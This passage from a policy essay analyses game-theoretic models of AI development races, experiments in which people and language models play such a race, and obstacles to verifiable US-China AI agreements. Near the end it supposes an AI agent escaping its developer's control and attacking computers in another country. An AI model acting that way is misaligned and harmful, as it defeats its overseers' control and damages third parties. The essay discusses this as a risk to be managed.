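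The model produces four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, but to race if it expects the other to race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses, but the lagging one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal states with little uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, according to the model's formulas. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust world, and above that both pause. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent.

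If one state has a lead large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both pause, the Trust world disappears. Both states race when the cost is below about 1.4, and both pause when it is above about 3.6. Between those values the game is Subversion, in which the lagging state can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. A treaty between unequal states may therefore need to give the weaker one something in return for pausing, as in chicken, while equals mostly need assurance that the other will pause.

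These thresholds are not very high. Anyone who thinks that losing control would mean human extinction would probably consider it far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and by this model should want to pause even if rivals did not. But the 15 percent figure is an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, the typical estimate for extinction is around 5 percent, but a large minority or more put at least a 10 percent chance on extremely bad outcomes. The researchers were estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, not the extra risk from racing to build it. And if careful development also carried some risk, a pause would protect the states less than the model implies.

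With a 5 percent risk instead of 15, two equal states race up to a cost of about 2.9 and both pause above about 5.2, so the range of costs that produces the Trust world narrows at both ends. Lowering the risk makes racing safer but also less useful in this model, because the same number determines how much speed a state gains by racing. In reality, a state might save a lot of time at little risk, or very little time at great risk.

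### Whose payoffs count

Roussel and colleagues accept that leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, and argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, and the new government safety institutes. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns researchers and the public rather than the leaders who would decide.

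*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is less encouraging about Washington, where the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI. The paper also quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Such officials would consider being left behind almost as bad as the disaster itself, so they would need to be very sure that a rival would pause too before pausing themselves.

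The two sides may also believe they are playing different games. In the worked example with a 12 percent joint risk, suppose one state thinks the disaster would cost 15 and the other thinks it would cost 30. The less worried state sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The other would pause if its rival did, but if it understands its rival's view, it races too. If it put the cost at 60, it would pause even though its rival raced. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to make both pause. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks alike, and they expect the incentives to favour acceleration until the danger is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other does.

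States can also misread each other in the opposite direction. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they cite research that traces the story of such a race almost entirely to American sources. If they are right, the United States may be preparing for a prisoner's dilemma with a rival that would prefer to pause, and its preparations could convince China that it has to race. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes both countries as accelerating investment despite acknowledging the potential for catastrophe. Both accounts could be true, since a country can invest heavily in AI without trying to be the first to reach superintelligence.

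A state also consists of people and groups with different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American governing party that also has to win the next presidential election. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace for their companies, but Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. Katzke and Futerman's argument is especially weak here because they count extreme concentration of power as a danger to the state that wins, but the few people who would hold that power might consider it a prize.

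Most of these models also give each side only two choices, though *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lets the level of safety vary by degree. Real developers can race with more or less care. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option, in which a state keeps developing but spends more on safety, would be rational in some circumstances if it were added.

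## How racing lowers the level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can choose any level of safety from none to complete, rather than only whether to race or pause. Safety slows a team down, and the first team to finish determines the outcome for everyone. In equilibrium, the teams usually take fewer precautions than they would all like.

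### A race with degrees of safety

Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because the losers never use their AI.

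A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the teams hate losing to each other. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the stronger one leads by Δ. The weaker team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the stronger one, by a margin of more than Δ. If the stronger team's safety is s, the weaker team can therefore win with a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the stronger team win, it expects (1 − e)s. It will accept losing as long as

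s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The stronger team wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses the highest level of safety that its rival won't undercut. This level is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The weaker team chooses Δ/e − Δ, which is just low enough that the stronger team would lose if it were any safer.

For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.0 and 0.8 and the enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the winner's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The weaker team sets its safety at 0.2. It could win by going slightly lower, but its expected payoff would then be a little under 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it already expects from losing.

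Both teams would prefer that both choose complete safety. The stronger team would still win, and would get 1 instead of 0.4, while the weaker team would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the stronger team chose complete safety, the weaker one could lower its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect almost 0.8. The stronger team therefore doesn't risk choosing complete safety.

The chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity is:

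| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

This is the simplest version of the idea that a lead gives room for caution. The teams' capabilities matter only through the gap between them, and the leader uses its whole lead for safety. People who want a careful developer to get ahead and then slow down are relying on something like this formula. But trying to widen a lead may also make the rival more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent. A real leader might also prefer to use its lead for something other than safety, such as gaining customers.

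### More teams, more enmity and more information

To compare races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, and skimping on safety helps less. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and teams take no precautions.

They also vary what the teams know. The table below shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas for µ = 2, meaning that the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

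| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, partly because the two strongest are likely to be closer in capability. With µ = 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five. But adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take most of the risks and are less likely to win against many rivals. In this case, with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

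A more surprising result is that teams may cut more corners on safety when they know more about capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins, and it might add risk to a race it would have won anyway. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If all the teams know every team's capability, two that are nearly level will both cut corners, however strong they are.

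This ranking can also change. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 35 percent when the teams know each other's capabilities and 72 percent when each knows only its own. Teams that don't much mind losing take fewer risks when they can see even a modest gap in capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy may destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement, an effect their model leaves out. They are more confident about encouraging teams to merge than about secrecy.

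### Luck and careless losers

In this race, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and use a number, m, for how decisive the race is. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time at m = 6 and about 88 percent at m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

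Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives an example with an enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer than private, though complete ignorance is still at least as safe as either.

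It is hard to say whether real AI races are decisive in this sense. Emery and colleagues suggest that a race is more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if someone still has to find the right algorithm among many candidates.

The draft also lets the losers' systems cause harm, as they could if several states had advanced AI by the end of the race. This adds risk because losers tend to be less capable and to have taken fewer precautions. It also weakens each state's incentive to take precautions, since its own provide less safety and it can free ride on its rival's. By the draft's formula, if neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each state chooses 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

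### Laggards and the temptation to deploy

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over time. The states gain technical knowledge at unpredictable rates, so the one behind can catch up. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

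Whether a narrow lead is dangerous depends on the rival. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a hostile laggard that is not far behind may gamble on a risky version of the AI because it has no other way to win, and then the danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is close enough to win by cheating but too far behind to win fairly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard never wins when capabilities are known, and a larger lead never increases the danger.

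A lead allows the leader to be cautious mostly when it is too large for the laggard to overcome by taking risks, or when the laggard can tolerate losing. A leader slightly ahead of a bitter rival should worry about the rival's next move, and may deploy early to act before the rival does.

Stafford and colleagues also find that research that makes a technology safer can increase the danger. Suppose a new system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which is high enough that both states wait. If researchers cut the chance to 10 percent and one state then decides to deploy, the immediate risk rises from zero to 10 percent. A further cut to 5 percent would halve the risk, since the state is deploying anyway. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the model, where improvements reliably reduce the total risk once a technology is safe enough.

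That point comes earlier when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have deployed the more dangerous version too. The risk of tempting someone to deploy is greatest when states are still holding back. For example, a more reliable off switch could persuade a government to use a system that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

### When a shared disaster doesn't make rivals wait

A larger disaster might seem to give rivals a stronger reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revision of the "Suicide Region" paper from December 2025, argues that it may give them no reason at all. Two states can each deploy an AI system worth V, at a cost of I. The system works with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

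- for the state that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose that π is 0.5, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 200. The first state expects −60 and the other expects −100, so each would rather go first, even at an expected loss. If D is 1,000, the expected payoffs are −460 and −500, and going first is still better by 40.

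Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which states deploy at an expected loss. In this example, it runs from V = 20 to V = 220 when D is 200, and up to V = 1,020 when D is 1,000. The region therefore widens as the disaster gets worse.

The algebra is right, but it compares going first with letting the rival go first at the same moment with an equally dangerous system. If both states waited, each would get 0. Tan replies that once a race is under way, a state has to assume that its rival will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough expected loss makes mutual restraint stable, but they modelled the choice that states face before the race begins.

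Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, so a state may gain by waiting even if it is certain that its rival will eventually deploy. Suppose the rival would deploy a year later, when π has risen to 0.8. The state that waits then expects −0.2 × 200 = −40, which is better than the −60 it expects from deploying now. If D is 1,000, it expects −200 instead of −460. The disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, so a worse disaster strengthens the case for waiting. Tan's result is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a race, when a state thinks its rival is about to deploy.

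Fear of disaster can also speed a state up if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If D is 200, a state that puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 gains a further 20 by going first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium", and it rises to 100 if D is 1,000. Two rival states could each believe their own system is the safer one, and at least one of them would be wrong.

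Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led to something like liability or a shared prize. This seems too strong. An accident that frightened both governments might change what each expected the other to do, and the case for going first depends on that expectation.

Tan's view of inspections is close to that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A state that can see its rival is years away from deploying has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival about to finish may rush.

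### People playing the race

In many economics experiments on contests, people often take more risks when doing so helps them beat someone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment of this kind about an AI race. Players recruited online acted as companies and competed in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Players could see what their rival had done in earlier rounds.

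The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. The winner then risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk.

The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

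At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who always plays safe earns 59 units on average against a rival who does the same, while one who always plays unsafe against that rival earns about 12. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, playing unsafe earns slightly more than playing safe, about 7 units rather than 5. The choice between these two fixed strategies is therefore a stag hunt, yet players in the riskier groups still chose unsafe more than half the time. Mistrust would explain this, but so would players passing the comprehension test without having worked out the odds, or not caring much about £2.

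People did not play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, although Domingos and Han had predicted that they would. A player's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand in a separate task, didn't predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

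The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. Among players who had just chosen unsafe while their rival played safe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

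Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would play without one. But a large risk to the winner alone wasn't enough to make most players choose safety.

### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices among seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose unsafe 56 percent of the time over the same rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22 and 33 percent. For the other five models, Pham and colleagues give rates at each level of risk, with 20 players for each figure:

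| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | People (from round 2) | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models chose the unsafe option less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. On average, GPT-5.4-nano chose it about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move.

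The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 percent of the time in three-, four- and five-player races respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 percent of the time. Neither model showed the steady decline in safety that more rivals might produce. But the payoffs in each round also change with the number of players, so this is a poor test of Armstrong and colleagues' prediction.

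It isn't clear that models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models are also easy to steer. Telling a model it represented a bold executive rather than a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence of how states or firms would behave. They would matter more if a developer let AI agents make such decisions, since its level of safety might then depend on its choice of model and the wording of the instructions.

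### Relaxing the assumptions

These models mostly assume that safety slows a developer down. As that slowdown shrinks, the race becomes safer quite quickly. In the earlier example of two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if each unit of safety reduced speed by half as much, the weaker team would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap. The winner's safety would double from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 percent. If safety didn't slow them down at all, both teams would choose full safety. Reducing the slowdown always helps in this model because one of the teams will deploy anyway. In Stafford and colleagues' model, where states can wait, it may also tempt one of them to stop waiting.

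Safety measures can make a system perform worse as well as delay its development. When they reduce performance, the pressure on a state to weaken them continues after the system is built. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with him. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command".

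The incentive to cut corners in these models also depends heavily on the assumption that one winner takes most of the prize. In Tan's example, a state prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 20. If the second state receives a quarter of the prize, that threshold doubles to 40, and if the two share equally, neither gains by going first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a good outcome for second place corresponds to low enmity, which also makes the race safer. But if several developers can do well, several powerful systems will probably be in use at once, and all of them have to be safe, because a careless loser can cause a disaster too.

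A team also has less reason to race a careless rival if a disaster would harm only the rival. In the two-team example, a disaster leaves both teams with nothing, so letting a careless rival win is worth only 0.2 to the weaker team. Suppose instead that a rival's disaster would not harm the weaker team, which would get 0.5 from losing whether or not the rival's AI works. It would then undercut the stronger team only if that team's safety were above 0.7. The winner's safety therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which halves the chance of disaster.

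If all the harm from a team's disaster fell on outsiders, the team would lose nothing by cutting safety, and in this model it would take no precautions. A firm whose product would mostly hurt outsiders is closer to this case than a state whose own citizens are at risk.

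## Why agreements between states are hard to trust

In most of these models, the racers would all gain if they could agree to be careful and trust one another to keep the agreement. States find this hard for at least three reasons. A state may later have reason to break its promise (the commitment problem). It may alarm its rival by trying to protect itself (the security dilemma). And its rival may have no good way to check whether it is keeping the agreement (the verification problem).

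Checking that a state is complying with an agreement and ensuring that it will keep complying require different remedies, though people often confuse the two problems. An inspector can confirm that a state is keeping its promise this year, but can't stop it from deciding to break that promise next year.

### Promises that become worth breaking

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all. War is expensive, so some peaceful settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. He argued that one reason is that states know things about their own strength that others don't, and have reasons to lie about them. But he also argued that states may be unable to commit themselves to a settlement, even when each knows everything about the other.

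The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose two states are racing for a prize worth 100. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning and the laggard 40 percent, and the expense and danger of racing leave each worse off by 10. The leader can expect 50 from the race and the laggard 30. If the laggard stopped and the leader later handed over 40, the leader would keep 60 and both would be 10 better off.

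The agreement is hard to trust because the laggard has to stop now, while the leader doesn't have to share until later. Suppose that by then the laggard's chance of winning a renewed contest has fallen to 5 percent. The leader could expect 85 from such a contest (95 less the cost of 10), so it won't give up more than 15 to avoid one. The laggard foresees this and races, because 15 is less than the 30 it expects from racing. In this example, which uses invented figures, the agreement fails even though neither side has lied or misunderstood anything.

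The problem gets worse the further power shifts. If the laggard would still have a 30 percent chance in a renewed contest, the leader would give up as much as 40 to avoid it, and they could settle on 35. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence is therefore least believable if the first owner of superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, as many advocates of racing expect. States that expect smaller and slower gains can keep renegotiating while both still have some leverage.

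A pause has a similar weakness, because a state can use the time to collect chips and work out new ideas on paper. If it later breaks the agreement, it will then get further before anyone responds.

Leaders also make promises that their successors would have to keep. When US President Donald Trump met China's President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He meant this as reassurance, but it covers only the time that both men are in office, and his term ends in January 2029.

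### Protection that looks like a threat

A security dilemma can arise even when both states want only safety. One arms to protect itself, and the other arms too because it can't be sure of the first state's motives. Both end up poorer and no safer.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the problem depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A rough test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The other is whether the means of defence look different from the means of attack. Together they give four situations:

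| | Attack and defence look alike | Attack and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors have good prospects |
| **Defence has the advantage** | States alarm one another, but each can protect itself at a bearable cost | The safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

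Suppose it takes three dollars of defence to offset one dollar of attack, and nobody can tell the two apart. Each state must then allow for its rival spending its whole budget on attack. Two states with equal budgets can't both feel safe, however peaceful they are.

AI used for attack is hard to tell from AI used for defence. The same chips can train a medical model or a military one. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's systems. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could make much the same argument about American models, and both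 could be sincere.

It is less clear whether attack has the advantage. A defender who gets a new model first can use it to repair software before attackers have anything as good. But attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, and repairs are often slow. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would favor attack or defense. Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the truth. Jervis points out that most European leaders before 1914 thought attack had the advantage, and trench warfare proved them wrong too late to prevent the war. AI may belong in the most dangerous of the four cases mainly because governments act as if it does.

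Some AI work does look defensive. A state that develops better shutdown mechanisms gives its rival little to fear, especially if it publishes them.

The security dilemma is also a limited explanation, because it assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition". If each really wants to come out ahead, part of the conflict would remain even if they understood each other perfectly.

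### Inspection that gives too much away

Rivals could save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs inspections thorough enough to catch cheating, but these may also show a rival where the inspected state is weak. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War.

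Two states can fail to reach an agreement that both want. Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Cheating is then worthwhile unless inspectors have at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the agreement benefits each state by 10, and that inspections certain to catch every violation would expose secrets worth 25. If less thorough inspections expose proportionally less, neither state will accept inspections with more than a 40 percent chance of catching a violation. Inspections that both would accept are therefore too weak to deter cheating, so the states make no agreement.

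Either of two changes could make the agreement work. If inspectors found a method that exposed secrets worth only 15 even at full thoroughness, states would accept inspections with up to a 67 percent chance of detecting cheating. Alternatively, if the penalty for cheating rose from 20 to 70, a 30 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

AI is an especially hard case because an inspector could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. The inspector would then have the whole model, whereas counting missiles doesn't give an inspector a missile. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspections expose more when armed forces and civilian businesses both use a technology heavily. For example, one data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an air force, though a treaty inspector might be interested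 only in the air force.

Chatham House considers enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for both China and the United States currently, but for different reasons. China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Better inspection technology would help only with China's objection.

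### What inspectors could check

Verification is easiest for large physical things and hardest for ideas:

| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check it | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Advanced chips | Factory and sales records, counts of installed chips | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make its own |
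| Large training runs | Records that the chips save as they work | Use unregistered chips or fake the records |
| Better algorithms | Little beyond interviews and intelligence work | Tell nobody |
| Models held internally | Visits, and tests with the developer's help | Move a copy elsewhere |

The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips or more, and enough electricity to supply a city. Data centers that size are hard to hide from satellites. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. With a record of every chip that left the factory, inspectors could estimate how much computing power each country has.

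Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the recorded runs could have produced the snapshots. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. If a centre had 100,000 chips and used 1 percent of them for a forbidden run, the probability that a random sample of 300 included at least one of those chips would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. But inspectors couldn't check chips they didn't know existed, and the inspected state would have to trust that the checking equipment wouldn't leak its secrets.

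Better algorithms can undermine agreements that limit computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady. A lower limit would cover more ordinary businesses, and forbidden projects would be easier to hide because they would need fewer chips.

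Models that a developer keeps for its own use are also hard to monitor, because the developer can use them for further AI research without any outsider ever seeing them. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Governments struggle to monitor such models even at home, and Chatham House reports that regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

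Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies to fail-safe design. To convince a rival that its monitoring works, a state might have to explain how, which could help the rival defeat the monitoring. Two states could therefore probably check compliance with a limit on very large training runs sooner than they could check each other's safeguards.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Chip export controls were not part of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). That month, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

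Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, but the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

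Neither statement settled how the channel would work. The White House didn't say what counts as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

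*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November talks between the US and China should define a major risk and agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. Such terms would have given each side some reason to comply.

On 10 November, Bessent described more modest aims. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

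The main announced result of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a less specific account, in which Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

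Even his account leaves the scope of the pledge unclear. AsiaOne quotes him as referring at one point to "any military decisions" and saying at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower wording might allow an AI system to choose and strike a single target on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Satellite images can't show whether a human approved a strike, or whether they had two hours or two seconds to consider it. And in a war, a state that thinks its enemy has removed humans from its military decisions will be tempted to do the same to keep up.

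The pledge is therefore mostly a statement of intentions. It may still give officers and officials on both sides a reason to object to a fully automatic system. It also goes further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Joe Biden said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

By early December, neither government had announced that the November talks had produced a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or a common standard for testing models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

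The incident channel could become more useful than the pledge because it would add information. Suppose an AI agent escaped its developer's control in one country and attacked computers in the other. The victim might take this for a deliberate attack, and both governments would want to correct the mistake quickly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. But such channels help only if both sides answer, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

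A state that sends an alert also reveals to a rival that its model has failed, and perhaps how. States will be most willing to send an alert when the rival would have noticed the failure anyway, and least willing when the rival hasn't noticed an accident that revealed something useful about a secret system.

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, adds that incident alerts work only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements are closer to what fail-safe AI needs, but they are also more likely to involve secrets that both sides want to protect.

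### The Paris Call and the United Nations

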